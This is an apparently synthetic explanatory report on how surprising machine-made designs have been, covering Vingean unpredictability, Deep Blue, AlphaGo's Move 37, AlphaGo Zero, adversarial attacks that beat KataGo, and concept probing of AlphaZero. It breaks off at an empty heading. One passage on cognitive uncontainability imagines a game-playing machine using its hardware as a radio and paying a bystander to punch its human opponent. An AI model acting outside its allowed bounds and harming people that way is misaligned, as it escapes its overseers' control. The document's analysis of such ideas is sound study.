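# How surprising machine-designed artifacts have been in practice

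## What Vingean unpredictability claims and how to tell kinds of surprise apart

A machine-designed artifact is a move, plan, algorithm, neural network, chip layout or circuit whose specific form came from a program rather than a person. Programs have produced such artifacts since at least the 1990s, and some of the results surprised the specialists who first examined them. Writers on artificial intelligence often cite these cases as evidence about how well people can predict the work of a designer smarter than they are. One proposed limit, called Vingean unpredictability, is that people cannot predict the exact choices of an agent smarter than they are in a domain, even when they can predict that it will reach its goal.

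The name comes from Vernor Vinge, a mathematician at San Diego State University who also wrote science fiction. After "Bookworm, Run!", an early story about a chimpanzee with enhanced intelligence, the obvious sequel was one about the first enhanced human being. Vinge never wrote it. In a recollection that Arbital's *Vinge's Law* reprints, he describes trying something similar and getting a rejection letter from the editor John Campbell: "Sorry—you can't write this story. Neither can anyone else." An author has to supply the character's thoughts, and an author who could supply the thoughts of a much smarter person would already be that smart. Vinge's practical advice was to keep such characters offstage, or to write them as children, in disguise, or senile. (Arbital was an online encyclopedia, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, wrote much of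 its material on AI.)

As the novelist Larry Niven observed, an author can spend months on a puzzle that a character solves in seconds. The author can also plant the means of solving it a few chapters earlier. These tricks make the character quick and well equipped, which is easier to fake than having better ideas than the author.

In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, a paper for a NASA symposium, Vinge (1993) turned the writer's problem into a forecast. He reported that writers of technically careful science fiction were running into "an opaque wall across the future" because their extrapolations led to machines of greater than human intelligence, and they could not predict what would come after.

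### The argument from Deep Blue

The nonfictional version of the argument usually takes as its example Deep Blue, the IBM chess computer that beat world champion Garry Kasparov in a six-game match in 1997. Feng-hsiung Hsu and Murray Campbell developed it with a few colleagues. IBM's account, *Deep Blue*, describes Campbell as an accomplished chess player.

1. Suppose that Campbell could predict, in every position, exactly where Deep Blue would move.
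2. He could then sit down at a board and play the move he predicted, every time.
3. He would be playing at least as well as Deep Blue.
4. He could not play that well. So he could not predict its every move.

Arbital's *Vinge's Principle* states the general principle that, in domains too complicated for perfect play, less intelligent agents cannot predict the exact moves of more intelligent ones. Anyone who writes a superhuman chess program therefore gives up the ability to predict its exact moves.

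The programmers still knew what the moves were for. According to Arbital's *Vingean reflection*, knowing how Deep Blue searched the tree of possible continuations gave them good grounds for an abstract belief that it was "trying to win". In *Belief in Intelligence*, Yudkowsky (2008) asks what such a belief means if it doesn't predict any single move. Suppose that Kasparov plays an ordinary grandmaster, Mr. G. A weak player trying to guess either man's next move can only pick the best move he can find himself, so he makes the same guess for both. Yet he expects Kasparov to win. This is a prediction about the class of final positions the game will reach, and it can turn out false.

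Readers of the essay pointed out that predictable outcomes often follow from unpredictable steps. One gave the example of a pinball, which ends up in the hole even though nobody can calculate its bounces. Another replied that the odds of each bounce are enough to derive where the ball ends up, while the odds of each of Kasparov's moves would not be enough to predict the result without knowing that he wants to win. A third reader's example, the thermostat, is harder to dismiss. If a thermostat is set to 20°C, the room's temperature is predictable as long as the heating works, but nobody can say when the heating will switch on, because that depends on the weather and how many people are in the room. So even devices with little or no intelligence show this pattern. Deep Blue differs from the thermostat because a person watching it can see the whole board and still cannot work out its move, whereas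 a person watching a thermostat lacks facts about the weather.

### RandomBlue

Arbital's *Vingean uncertainty* illustrates the difference with a thought experiment. Before each of Deep Blue's moves, a person assigns a probability to every legal move. A second machine, RandomBlue, picks its moves at random according to those probabilities. The person has the same expectations about either machine's next move, but expects Deep Blue to win the game and RandomBlue to lose.

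In the extreme case, the person knows nothing about chess strategy and gives each of Deep Blue's twenty legal moves a probability of 5%. These probabilities are calibrated, since over many turns Deep Blue will play the moves he rates at 5% about 5% of the time. Deep Blue would still easily beat him, but the RandomBlue he builds from these probabilities picks legal moves at random, and a careful beginner would beat it.

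A reasoner with unlimited computing power could not hold both expectations at once. The probability of an entire game is the product of the probabilities of its moves, each one given the moves before it:

P(m₁, …, mₙ) = P(m₁) × P(m₂ | m₁) × … × P(mₙ | m₁, …, mₙ₋₁)

The chance that the machine wins is the sum of these products over all the games that it wins, so identical factors give an identical sum. People can hold both expectations because nobody can compute that sum for chess. Their confidence in Deep Blue comes from its record and its construction, and they cannot check it against their guesses about single moves.

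A person should also react in opposite ways to an unexpected move from the two machines. Deep Blue plays the move it rates highest, so if it plays z when the person expected x, it rated z above x and every other legal move. Perhaps x was worse than it looked, but since z beat all the other moves too, z was probably better than he had thought, and he should now expect to lose sooner. If RandomBlue plays z, it has randomly picked a move he had good reason to think poor, so he should expect to win sooner.

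Surprise alone therefore doesn't indicate quality. *Unpredictability of AI* (Yampolskiy, 2019) proposes measuring unpredictability as Bayesian surprise, the difference between a predictor's beliefs before and after an observation. This is usually calculated as the Kullback–Leibler divergence, Σ P(h | d) log [P(h | d) / P(h)], where d is the observation and the sum runs over all hypotheses h. The result is never negative, and a brilliant move and a blunder can score equally high.

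### How far the principle reaches

Vinge's Principle fails in domains that are simple and closed. A person who knows the basic strategy of tic-tac-toe can always draw, even against a perfect opponent, so there is no superhuman play to be unpredictable. A perfect player might still choose at random between equally good squares, but none of its moves would be beyond the person's understanding. Arbital's *Cognitive uncontainability* points out that even tic-tac-toe may not be closed in practice, because a machine that could use its transistors as a radio and pay a bystander to punch the human player would have options outside the game.

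A reader of the Arbital article on Vinge's Principle raised a different doubt. A person could execute Deep Blue's program by hand, line by line on paper, and arrive at its exact moves, so is the machine smarter or just faster? Arbital restricts the principle to prediction without machine aid, which still allows pencil and paper. But Kasparov's essay *The Chess Master and the Computer*, in The New York Review of Books, gives Deep Blue's speed as 200 million possible moves a second. A person who checked one a second without sleeping would need more than six years to reproduce one second of its work. The reader still has a point about the kind of superiority involved. Vinge separated "weak superhumanity", a human-like mind that runs faster, from a strong form that speed alone would not produce, and he doubted that a thousand years of a dog's thinking would add up to one human insight. By that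 distinction, Deep Blue's superiority looks like a matter of speed, because its individual operations were simple enough for any patient person to follow.

The principle is also weaker than its reputation. Yampolskiy presents it as a proof by contradiction: a person who could accurately predict a superintelligence's decisions could make the same decisions, and would then be as smart as the superintelligence, which is by definition smarter than any person. This rules out only accurate prediction of all the decisions. Yampolskiy grants that people may still predict better than chance, and he distinguishes unpredictability from unexplainability. A club player who guesses thirty of Deep Blue's forty moves in a game is therefore not a counterexample to Vinge's Principle, nor is a grandmaster who understands all forty as soon as they are played. A superhuman designer could satisfy the principle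 even if it produced only modest improvements that every expert understood immediately.

### Surprise without superior skill

A program may also be unpredictable to people without being any smarter than they are. Arbital, Yudkowsky's own encyclopedia, concedes that in a rich domain a program might search a part of the space of options that people find difficult to handle, and so surprise them while being less competent overall. It adds that most anecdotes about algorithms doing surprising things can be viewed this way. This fits poorly with a rule of thumb in Yampolskiy, that the amount of surprise is proportional to the gap in intelligence between predictor and predicted. Yampolskiy also quotes Arbital's point but does not reconcile the two. Arbital's point seems the safer guide, if only because a random number generator, which has no intelligence, is as unpredictable as anything can be.

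One of Deep Blue's own moves seems to be an example. On its 44th move in the first game of the 1997 match, it made a rook move that Kasparov could not explain. According to The Conversation's *Twenty years on from Deep Blue vs Kasparov*, one of its designers later said that a glitch had kept the program from choosing any of the moves it had analysed, so it picked one at random. Kasparov won the game, but by this account he took the move for deep strategy. The forecaster Nate Silver, as cited by Andy Boyd of the University of Houston, argued that this badly shook Kasparov's confidence. Kasparov did not win another game in the match, but it is uncertain how much the episode affected his play, and Boyd thinks nobody will ever fully know.

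If the designer's story is right, Deep Blue acted like RandomBlue for one move. Kasparov concluded that a baffling move was probably a strong one. That is correct for Deep Blue in general, but it misled him here because the program had not used its scoring to choose this move. He could not have known this from the board alone. He would have needed to know how the program chose the move, or to have had time to test it.

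### Options that people cannot imagine or recognise

Vingean unpredictability is one route to a broader condition called cognitive uncontainability. An agent is cognitively uncontainable when people cannot think of all its options, so it may choose one they never considered. That option need not be hard to understand, and may even seem obvious once people see it.

Strong cognitive uncontainability also requires that the agent use facts people lack, and that they would not recognise its solution as good even if they saw it in advance. Arbital illustrates this with the problem of cooling a house in the eleventh century. People of the time could have understood a plan to run river water over nearby surfaces, but not a drawing of an air conditioner. *Strong uncontainability*, an article on the forum LessWrong, explains that someone who happened to imagine the exact blueprint would still not expect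 the device to work until he had learned how pressure relates to temperature and how electricity drives a compressor.

Some arguments for expecting the strong form from machines appeal to the richness of a domain. The stock example is human psychology, which is full of exploits that surprised people when they were discovered. Others appeal to history, since people in the tenth century could not have foreseen what people in the twentieth would be able to do, although both were human. The arguments against it point to domains that people understand well, such as chemistry, where no intelligence, however great, will turn lead into gold with ordinary reagents. By this standard, a board game or a piece of pure mathematics should be poor ground for the strong form. No undiscovered physical law can decide a chess game, though the rules may have far too many consequences to survey. A circuit on a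 laboratory bench may be better ground, because the bench may have physical properties that the engineers left out of their models.

Neither form of uncontainability settles whether people could understand the solution afterwards. An eleventh-century builder could be taught how an air conditioner works, but a chimpanzee could not. *Strong uncontainability* leaves open whether a superintelligence might have methods that nobody could explain to people, even after the fact. Vinge makes a similar comparison in Lightspeed's interview *Vernor Vinge*. He says that one could bring Mark Twain into the twenty-first century and explain it to him in a day or two, but that no explanation would work on a goldfish. He expected people to be in the goldfish's position once superhuman intelligence existed.

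Others thought that was much too sweeping. In replies included in Yampolskiy's survey, the philosopher Nick Bostrom expected economic rationality to make some behaviour of competing superintelligences predictable, and the physicist Michael Nielsen suggested using the laws of physics to rule out possibilities. Arbital partly agrees. Someone who found a giant alien machine could guess that its metal pipes were meant to keep their shape and its superconducting cables to carry power, without knowing what the whole machine was for.

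The cases matter partly because of a further claim, that AI systems designed by AI would be unrecognisable to people. This claim goes well beyond Vinge's Principle, which is about predicting exact choices, and it needs separate premises about what the AI designers would be free to change.

### How the programs search

Most programs that have produced noted designs run the same basic loop. A generator produces a candidate from a search space, which is the set of designs the program can propose. The program uses an evaluator, which is a test or a score, to determine which candidates are better. The generator then produces new candidates, usually drawing on those that scored well, and the loop repeats thousands or billions of times. Deep Blue ran a version of this loop for every move. It generated continuations, scored the resulting positions with a formula its engineers had tuned, and chose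 the move that held up best against the opponent's strongest replies.

The main generators differ in where their proposals come from. In self-play with tree search, a program learns a game by playing against versions of itself. A neural network suggests promising moves, a look-ahead search tries them out, and the results train the network to suggest better ones. Evolutionary search keeps a population of designs, copies the better ones with random changes, sometimes combines two, and discards the rest. Gradient-based optimisation needs a design made of adjustable numbers and a score that changes smoothly with them, because calculus then gives the direction to adjust all the numbers at once. The newest of the four uses a language model, trained on vast amounts of human text and programs, to write a new program or edit an old one. A computer runs the result against tests, and the best attempts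 go back to the model as material for the next round.

People usually write the evaluator themselves, so they know what a winning design will score well on, but not which candidate will win. This helps explain why they can foresee the end and not the steps. Their forecast covers only the score, though, and a design that scores well in a simulation can fail on a workbench. People usually define the search space too. A program that can only rearrange parts from a human catalogue will never propose a new part, so its failure to surprise anyone is little evidence of what a less restricted search would find.

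### Five questions for each case

Reports of a "surprising" design tend to run several properties together. They come apart into five questions, each with its own kind of evidence.

1. Was the design improbable? It was if informed people, or a model trained on their choices, gave it a low probability beforehand. A recorded forecast is good evidence, and memories of astonishment are weaker. Move 37, which the program AlphaGo played against the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, is the famous candidate.
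2. Was it novel, meaning absent from earlier human work? The answer is only as good as the search behind it, and one forgotten patent can overturn it.
3. Was it different in kind? Here the test is whether its main working idea belongs to no category that experts were using. A design that improves a known one and keeps its main ideas is a refinement, however unexpected.
4. Is it opaque? An opaque design is one that experts cannot explain even after studying it and seeing it work. This can change, since an explanation may turn up years later. A design that is both opaque and different in kind counts as alien.
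5. Was it in fact better? That depends on the baseline, the human design or simpler method on the other side of the comparison, and on whether anyone checked the result outside the program's own evaluator.

An invented example shows how the answers can differ for a single design. A workshop that makes shelf brackets runs an evolutionary search, which scores each candidate by the load it carries in a simulation. The winner has a small notch close to the wall. Because notches weaken metal, the workshop's engineers had put the chance of one in that spot at one in a hundred, so the design is improbable. Then someone finds the same notch in a catalogue from 1920, so it is not novel. The bracket holds up a shelf the same way other brackets do, which makes it a refinement. For a month the design is opaque, because nobody can say why the notch helps, although filling it in lowers the score every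 time. Then the workshop cuts ten of the brackets from steel, and they break sooner than the plain bracket it already sells. The simulation had miscalculated the stress around the notch, which explains the high score and means the design was worse than the plain bracket from the start.

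## How unlikely AlphaGo's moves were by human standards

Go is a good test of whether a machine's choices were improbable because AlphaGo, one of the programs that surprised people, contained a model of what people would do. AlphaGo was built by DeepMind, a Google-owned artificial intelligence company in London. In March 2016 it beat Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 world titles, by four games to one in Seoul. Go players take turns placing black and white stones on a grid of 19 by 19 lines. The stones never move, but players can remove enemy stones by surrounding them, and whoever controls more of the board at the end wins.

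### Move 37

AlphaGo played Black in the second game. Its move 37 was a shoulder hit on the fifth line from the nearest edge. A shoulder hit is a stone placed diagonally next to an enemy stone, on the side facing the centre, to press it down towards the edge. The player who makes it gains influence over the surrounding area and lets the opponent take the territory underneath.

*Innovations of AlphaGo* (Baker and Fan, 2017) cites the traditional saying that the fourth line brings influence, the third territory, and the second only defeat. A shoulder hit therefore usually targets a stone on the third line. Lee's stone was on the fourth. When AlphaGo pressed it down from the fifth line, it offered White territory one line higher than usual, which was too generous by conventional teaching.

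One English-language commentator called the move very surprising, and the other thought it was a mistake. Lee took nearly 15 minutes to reply. Fan Hui, the European champion, had lost 5–0 to AlphaGo the previous October and then joined its team as an adviser. He also found the move odd, but after about ten seconds he saw how it connected with the 18 black stones already on the board.

Move 37 was improbable, but *AlphaGo Don't Care* (Kierulf, 2016) explained it in ordinary Go terms the same day. It pointed to two odd earlier moves. At move 13 AlphaGo had played at the top when professionals would first have extended at the bottom, and at move 15 it had made a threat that players usually save for much later. Moves 29 and 37 made the whole arrangement work, and Black even ended up with ten points of territory there.

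Move 37 also seems to have been good. AlphaGo won the game, but that is weak evidence about any single move. Better evidence comes from KataGo, an open-source program that plays at a superhuman level. According to AI Sensei's *AlphaGo vs Lee Sedol (Game 2)* (2019), KataGo would have made one other exchange first and then played the same move. A forecaster who knew KataGo but not professional practice might have found Move 37 quite likely.

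### How the search overruled the human model

*Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016) describes the version of AlphaGo that beat Fan. The version that beat Lee worked in much the same way. AlphaGo's policy network gives every legal move a probability. DeepMind trained it to imitate people, using 30 million positions from the KGS Go Server, where people play online. In positions it had not seen in training, the move it rated most probable matched the person's move 57% of the time. A second network, the value network, estimates who will win from a given position, and DeepMind trained it on games AlphaGo had played against itself.

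The search then explores possible continuations, thousands at a time. At each position it follows the move with the highest total of

Q + c × P / (1 + N).

P is the policy network's probability for the move, N is how often the search has tried it, and c is a weight that is the same for every move in the position. Q is the average evaluation of the positions the move has led to. In the strongest version, half of each evaluation came from the value network and half from a rollout, a fast simulated game played to the end. When time runs out, AlphaGo plays the move the search has tried most often.

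The part after the plus sign is a bonus that favors moves humans tend to play, and it shrinks as the search tries that move more often. Suppose the network gives a familiar move a probability of 50% and a strange one 0.01%. At first the familiar move's bonus is 5,000 times as large. If both moves have the same Q, the search will not try the strange one until it has tried the familiar one about 5,000 times, because 0.5 divided by 5,000 is 0.0001. After that, a high Q can keep the search coming back to the strange move, and its low starting probability matters less and less.

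Bailey (2017) points out in *Was AlphaGo's Move 37 Inevitable?* that move 37 must have had a very high Q, the search's estimate of a move's value, to overcome such a low starting probability. She attributes the high Q to the value network, since the program that played the rollouts had also learned from human positions. She argues that the move was not inevitable, because a second AlphaGo trained in the same way might never have explored such moves in self-play. Even the actual AlphaGo sampled at random during its search and might not have tried this move.

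DeepMind had a second policy network, improved through self-play, that beat the imitator in more than 80% of their games. But AlphaGo as a whole played better with the imitator. Silver and colleagues suggest this is because people consider a varied set of promising moves, while the self-play network concentrated on a single best one. AlphaGo therefore went into the match with a network that predicted human moves, which is why it was possible to estimate how likely a human was to play Move 37.

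### What one in ten thousand means

According to Google's data, Move 37 had a 1 in 10,000 chance "of being played by a human". The best source for this figure is a post the company published just after the match. DeepMind's *AlphaGo*, a later page about the project, repeats the figure, as does Fan on Google Arts & Culture. Fan attributes it to AlphaGo's own calculations and adds that no experienced player would ever have made the move. The figure is most likely P, the policy network's output.

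If so, the figure mostly reflects how amateurs play. In the documentary about the match, which Coconote's *Exploring Go, AI, and AlphaGo's Impact* transcribes, a team member says that training began with 100,000 games that strong amateurs had played online. Professionals might have been either more or less likely than amateurs to play Move 37. The network's 57% accuracy doesn't show how reliable the figure is either, because it measures only how often the network's first guess was right. To test the low estimates, someone would have to collect a very large number of moves that the network rated at 1 in 10,000 and count how often people had played them.

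Taken at face value, a probability of 1 in 10,000 is log₂(10,000) ≈ 13.3 bits of surprise, slightly more than 13 heads in a row with a fair coin. That is a lot for one move, but moves this unlikely are not necessarily rare as a group. With 36 stones on the board, at most 325 points were open. If nearly all of them had a 1 in 10,000 chance, together they would account for about 3% of human choices.

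Over a whole game, such small chances add up. *Measuring Human Adaptation to AI in Decision Making* (Shin, Kim and Kim, 2020) reports an average of 216 moves per game in a sample of Korean professional games. If the same ceiling applied to every move, people would play at most between five and six such moves, on average, in a game of that length. If each position instead offered only one move at 1 in 10,000, people would play one in about every 46 games. The published figure is compatible with either rate, because Google gave the probability of only one move.

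In the fourth game, Lee's 78th move turned a losing position around, and he went on to win. Google gives it the same 1 in 10,000 chance of being played, so the match's two most famous moves, one by each player, were equally improbable by this measure. Move 78 may have been less sound than its reputation suggests. Wikipedia's *AlphaGo* reports that Aja Huang, the program's lead programmer, later said a corrected AlphaGo would have answered it and kept its lead.

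Both moves were also options that any player could see. Experienced players could imagine a stone at Move 37's point on the fifth line, but they had learned not to consider it. In the tenth-anniversary essay *From games to biology and beyond*, DeepMind co-founder Demis Hassabis (2026) describes Move 37 as part of an entirely new strategy, but concedes that true invention would mean devising a game as deep as Go. AlphaGo could not have done that, because it searched only legal Go moves.

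### The early 3-3 invasion

A single move is hard to learn from because the same position will hardly ever come up again. AlphaGo also had a habit in a corner position that arises all the time, and that habit changed professional play much more visibly.

Players often begin by taking a 4-4 point, four lines in from both edges of a corner. The opponent can invade underneath it at the 3-3 point. People had known this invasion for a long time and considered it a mistake early in the game. It goes like this:

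1. The invader plays at 3-3, diagonally between the defender's stone and the corner.
2. The defender blocks on one side, and the invader extends along the other.
3. In the textbook sequence, the invader then pushes a stone under the defender's wall on the second line. The defender blocks it, the invader connects, and the defender repairs the weak point in the wall.
4. The invader now has a small, safe corner. The defender has a solid wall facing the rest of the board, which is worth more when the board is still empty.

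AlphaGo left out the exchanges in the third step. As Baker and Fan explain, this makes the corner slightly less secure, but the invader can still save it by escaping along the side or by finishing the old sequence later. If the defender prevents one, the other remains. The defender also gets only moderate influence. This is a refinement by the report's definitions, because it keeps the purpose of the invasion, which is to take the corner from under a 4-4 stone, and removes the exchanges that gave the defender more influence.

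An early invasion at the 3-3 point was still improbable by human standards. Michael Redmond, a professional of the highest rank, counted these invasions for AGA E-Journal's *AlphaGo-AlphaGo Game 3* (American Go Association, 2017). A version of AlphaGo called Master won all 60 of its online games against top professionals around the start of 2017 and invaded early at 3-3 in only two, which was still shocking, according to Redmond. In 50 games that AlphaGo played against itself, the early invasion appeared about 40 times. The comparison somewhat exaggerates the change, because both players in the self-play games could invade, sometimes repeatedly. The game Redmond was discussing had three such invasions.

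Professionals took up the invasion within months. At least one had tried it in an official game by April 2017. A later column in the AGA E-Journal describes it as common in any professional tournament, and reports that Ke Jie, whom many considered the best player in the world, had played it as early as Black's third move. According to the column, any strong player would have laughed at a weaker one who did this a year before. A forecast made in 2016 from human games would have been badly wrong about human games in 2018, even though neither the rules nor the players' abilities had changed.

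In *AlphaGo vs AlphaGo*, Fan analyses a self-play game in which White's 20th move is so strange that he assures readers it is not a misprint. He studied the move with two leading Chinese professionals, Gu Li and Zhou Ruiyang. They used tewari, a standard method that rearranges the order of moves to see whether one side has in effect made a known mistake. White came out ahead in several lines, but the three players reached no definite conclusion about the move.

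Gu and Zhou misjudged the position more than they misjudged the moves. Later in the same game they thought White was winning easily, while AlphaGo put White's chances at 51.5%. Fan also calls White's 126th move a mistake that gave up territory for nothing. Strong players could study these moves for hours and still had to qualify their judgements.

### A program that had never seen a human game

AlphaGo was trained on human games, so it was unclear whether its unusual moves were small departures from a human style or signs of a quite different way to play that this training was holding back. DeepMind's next program, AlphaGo Zero, made it possible to investigate this because it started from random moves and learned only from self-play (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*).

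AlphaGo Zero uses one network to estimate both move probabilities and who will win, and trains it on the results of its own searches and games. After three days and 4.9 million games of training, it won 100 games to none against the version that had defeated Lee.

Much of what AlphaGo Zero learned was familiar to human players. During training it discovered five corner sequences that professionals use, along with standard ideas about territory, influence and the life and death of groups. 47 hours into training, the corner sequence it played most often was a 3-3 invasion that is also common among professionals. People and the program found these sequences independently, which suggests that a good part of human Go knowledge reflects the game itself and not just tradition.

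AlphaGo Zero came to prefer a new variation of a known corner invasion, and it eventually favoured corner sequences that professionals had not known. It also learned in a strange order. A ladder, a zigzag chase that can run across the entire board, is among the first things a human beginner learns, but AlphaGo Zero understood ladders only much later in its training.

The most useful evidence comes from a comparison that separates skill from resemblance to people. Silver and colleagues trained a second network of the same design as AlphaGo Zero's to imitate human experts. It predicted professional moves more accurately than AlphaGo Zero's network, yet AlphaGo Zero was beating it within the first 24 hours of training. They conclude that AlphaGo Zero "may be learning a strategy that is qualitatively different to human play". The hedge is appropriate because lower accuracy shows only that AlphaGo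 Zero disagrees with professionals more often, which could be simply because professionals make mistakes. AlphaGo Zero's own corner sequences are better evidence of a different style, though even those developed from sequences that people already played.

### What professionals learned

If the programs' choices had been far outside human understanding, professionals should have struggled to learn more from them than particular moves. Shin, Kim and colleagues tested this in *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty*, using more than 5.8 million moves that professionals made between 1950 and 2021 and looking at the first 60 moves of each game.

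For every position, KataGo chose a move and estimated the chance of winning with that move and with the professional's. The quality score is 100 minus the difference in percentage points. If KataGo gives its own move a 52% chance and the professional's 49%, the professional scores 97. Because the score depends on KataGo's estimates, a change in fashion towards moves that programs rate highly would count as an improvement. But KataGo is so much stronger than any professional that its estimates are still the best available measure.

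About 40% of the professionals' moves matched KataGo's choice. That average covers the years after 2016, when players could study with programs, and it excludes the later stages of the game. Even so, a superhuman program and a human professional in the same position often choose the same move, more often than Move 37 alone would suggest. This agreement is compatible with Vinge's Principle.

The quality of players' moves had been nearly flat for 66 years, then rose sharply after 2016. Novelty rose as well. Shin and colleagues measured it by finding the first move in each game that produced a sequence absent from all earlier games in the database. Such a move had occurred by move 21 in 99% of games, so a novel move in this sense is common and need not be improbable. After 2016, players began making their first novel move earlier.

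In a statistical model that accounts for differences between players and the stage of the game, novel moves scored about 0.61 percentage points lower than other moves before superhuman programs arrived, and about 0.09 points lower afterwards. Professionals' traditional caution about new moves had therefore been justified on average, given what they knew at the time, but it was barely justified afterwards.

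Players might have achieved all this by memorising the programs' moves. Shin and colleagues tested for this in several ways. When they removed every human move that matched KataGo's choice, the quality of the rest still rose. It also rose in moves 21 to 50, where nearly every position is new and memorised openings have run out, and in replies to an opponent who had just departed from KataGo's preferred line. Novelty still rose in similar tests. When the researchers added 600,000 moves from games between programs to the database, as though they had come before 2016, players still seemed to depart from recorded play earlier than they used to.

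These tests make pure memorisation unlikely, but they don't prove that the programs caused the improvement, or that players improved by playing novel moves. The timing is some evidence that the programs were the cause. In a 2020 paper, Shin and colleagues examined 1.3 million moves by Korean professionals from January 2014 to March 2020. Players had been able to study AlphaGo's games since 2016, but those games showed only the moves it had played. Open-source programs such as Leela Zero, which arrived in October 2017, let players see how a program rated each alternative and how it would continue. The quality of the professionals' decisions clearly improved only after these programs arrived.

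Professionals were already copying the early 3-3 invasion in the spring of 2017. People could imitate a surprising move as soon as they saw it, but to judge when it was right, they needed a program they could use to analyze one position after another. They appear to have lacked information more than intelligence.

### The players that beat KataGo

The same programs had weaknesses that were just as hard to foresee. Before the Seoul match, Fan found a serious one in AlphaGo. In the film, a team member says the program could become "completely delusional" in some situations and treat a dead group of stones as alive. The team could not say in advance which situations would cause this, and it had not fully fixed the problem when the match began.

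Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, found a weakness of this sort in KataGo. They trained a second program solely to beat KataGo, by having it play KataGo instead of itself. It won more than 97% of its games, even when KataGo was searching deeply enough to play at a superhuman level. Yet the second program was poor at Go, and human amateurs beat it easily.

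The attacker's main method is to make a small living group inside KataGo's area and let KataGo surround it, so that KataGo's stones link up in a ring. The attacker then slowly surrounds the ring from outside. KataGo treats the ring as safe until it is too late to save it, and loses all those stones at once. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur who co-wrote the paper, learned the method and beat superhuman programs without a computer's help during the games.

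A machine discovered this cyclic attack, which professionals had not thought of in several years of playing against such programs. The machine was a weak player, so finding a surprising strategy did not require superior skill. The attack would fail against a competent person, who would notice a large group running out of room. It worked only because of something KataGo had failed to learn, and anyone could understand it once they had seen it.

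Defending against this weakness has proved harder than explaining it. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng et al., 2024) tested three defenses: training KataGo on positions that people had constructed to show the weakness, training it against a series of new attackers, and changing the design of its network. Some of these stopped known attacks, but none held up against a newly trained attacker. Most of the reliable new attacks again worked by capturing a ring of stones.

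## How far AlphaZero's chess departed from human ideas

AlphaGo Zero played corner sequences that professionals already used before it arrived at its own, so it is unclear from Go whether a much stronger player needs different kinds of ideas. Chess allows a closer look because players have named and published their ideas for centuries, and programmers have turned many of them into formulas for chess engines, the programs that play and analyse chess. Researchers can look for the same ideas inside a machine that learned the game without them.

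Like AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's AlphaZero (2017) combines a single network with a tree search and learned from self-play alone. According to BusinessWorld's *Chess Piece*, it played 1,200 games against Stockfish, the computer chess champion, whose programmers had supplied its chess knowledge. AlphaZero won 290, drew 886 and lost 24. Stockfish was itself far too strong for any person. If a large enough lead in skill always produced ideas that fit no human category, AlphaZero's games should contain some.

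### The style that grandmasters noticed

Matthew Sadler, a former British champion who wrote a book on AlphaZero, says players will first notice how its pieces "swarm around the opponent's king". AlphaZero also often pushed the pawns at the edge of the board. It gave up pawns and pieces for benefits that took many moves to appear, and it often played for active pieces rather than extra ones.

Each of these habits has human precedents. The edge pawn is usually the h-pawn, on the right-hand side of the board from White's point of view, and advancing it often threatens a king castled on that side. ChessBase's *How the AI Revolution Impacted Chess (1/2)* calls one such plan "not at all new", but adds that newer, neural-network engines value it much more than older ones did. The plan works well against the Grünfeld Defence, where Black's bishop on g7 gives the h-pawn a target.

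Long-term sacrifices are at least as old as gambits, centuries-old openings in which a player offers a pawn for quicker development. The player usually wants active pieces in return, so players who value activity also tend to be willing to sacrifice. ChessBase gives an example from 2019 in which Lc0, an open-source reimplementation of AlphaZero, was a pawn down against Stockfish but had much better placed pieces. Lc0 pushed its h-pawn to h4, h5 and h6 within five moves and crushed Stockfish's position.

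Beginners learn to count a pawn as one point, a knight or bishop as three, a rook as five and a queen as nine. AlphaZero seems to have been willing to give up more of these points for active pieces than most grandmasters would, and to wait longer for a return. That makes its style a refinement of human ideas. However, descriptions of its style come from people watching the games, who could easily miss an idea they had no name for.

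### Probing the network for human concepts

Concept probing tests whether a neural network represents human concepts, such as king safety, internally. The network turns a chess position into successive layers of numbers, called activations, before producing its output. A probe is a simple linear model trained to predict a concept from the activations at one layer. If it succeeds, the network has by that layer done most of the computation needed for the concept, or for something closely correlated with it.

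McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022), in *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, took many of their concepts from Stockfish 8's evaluation formula, which has separate terms for factors such as material (the value of the pieces on the board), mobility, king safety and threats. They added 116 concepts of their own, such as whether a player still has both bishops.

1. They took 100,000 positions from human games and calculated the concept's value, c, in each.
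2. They ran the positions through AlphaZero's network and recorded the activations, z, at one layer.
3. They fitted a probe g(z) = w·z + b, with a penalty that pushed most of the weights in w to zero.
4. They tested the probe on 30,000 other positions.

The score for concepts with a range of values is

r² = 1 − Σ(c − g(z))² / Σ(c − c̄)²,

where c̄ is the concept's average value. A perfect probe scores 1, and one that always guesses the average scores 0. The researchers repeated this for every layer of the network's main body and for versions of AlphaZero saved at different points in a million training steps. They kept the probes simple because a powerful probe might work out king safety by itself. They also probed the raw board and an untrained network, so they could tell what training had added.

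In the preprint *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021) found many human concepts in AlphaZero's network. Many concepts became much easier to read at around 32,000 training steps, and from 64,000 steps onwards a probe at the tenth layer recovered Stockfish's total score with an r² above 0.75.

In a separate analysis, the researchers used human chess concepts to predict AlphaZero's estimate of who would win. Material and space had a detectable weight by 2,000 training steps. King safety, threats and mobility gained a detectable weight after 8,000 steps, and their weights grew substantially from 32,000. By 128,000 steps, the relative values of the pieces were close to those that beginners learn.

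However, the reconstruction was incomplete. Probes for Stockfish's threats score did relatively poorly, and some concepts, mostly involving pawns, were hardly readable at any layer. Stockfish's material score became harder to read from the later layers after about 100,000 training steps. *How AlphaZero Learns Chess* describes this as AlphaZero's evaluation of material first moving closer to Stockfish's and then diverging from it. That would fit how readily AlphaZero sacrifices material. Another possible explanation is that the later layers hold the same information in a form that a linear probe cannot read, or discard it after using it.

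Some of the probe's errors came from how the two programs handle captures. In all 12 positions where the probe most overrated White's chances compared with Stockfish, White could capture Black's queen. Stockfish automatically searches further when captures are in progress, so its formula does not need to allow for them. AlphaZero's search can stop halfway through an exchange, so its network has to look ahead a little. This difference in how the programs divide work between search and evaluation can be mistaken for a difference in chess ideas.

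A probe can find only concepts that someone has already defined. The network had mostly computed the human concepts that McGrath and colleagues tested by its middle layers, and most of the patterns they extracted from later layers without human labels remain unexplained. The later layers were therefore a sensible place to look for any concepts in AlphaZero that didn't match human ones.

### Kramnik's assessment and the openings

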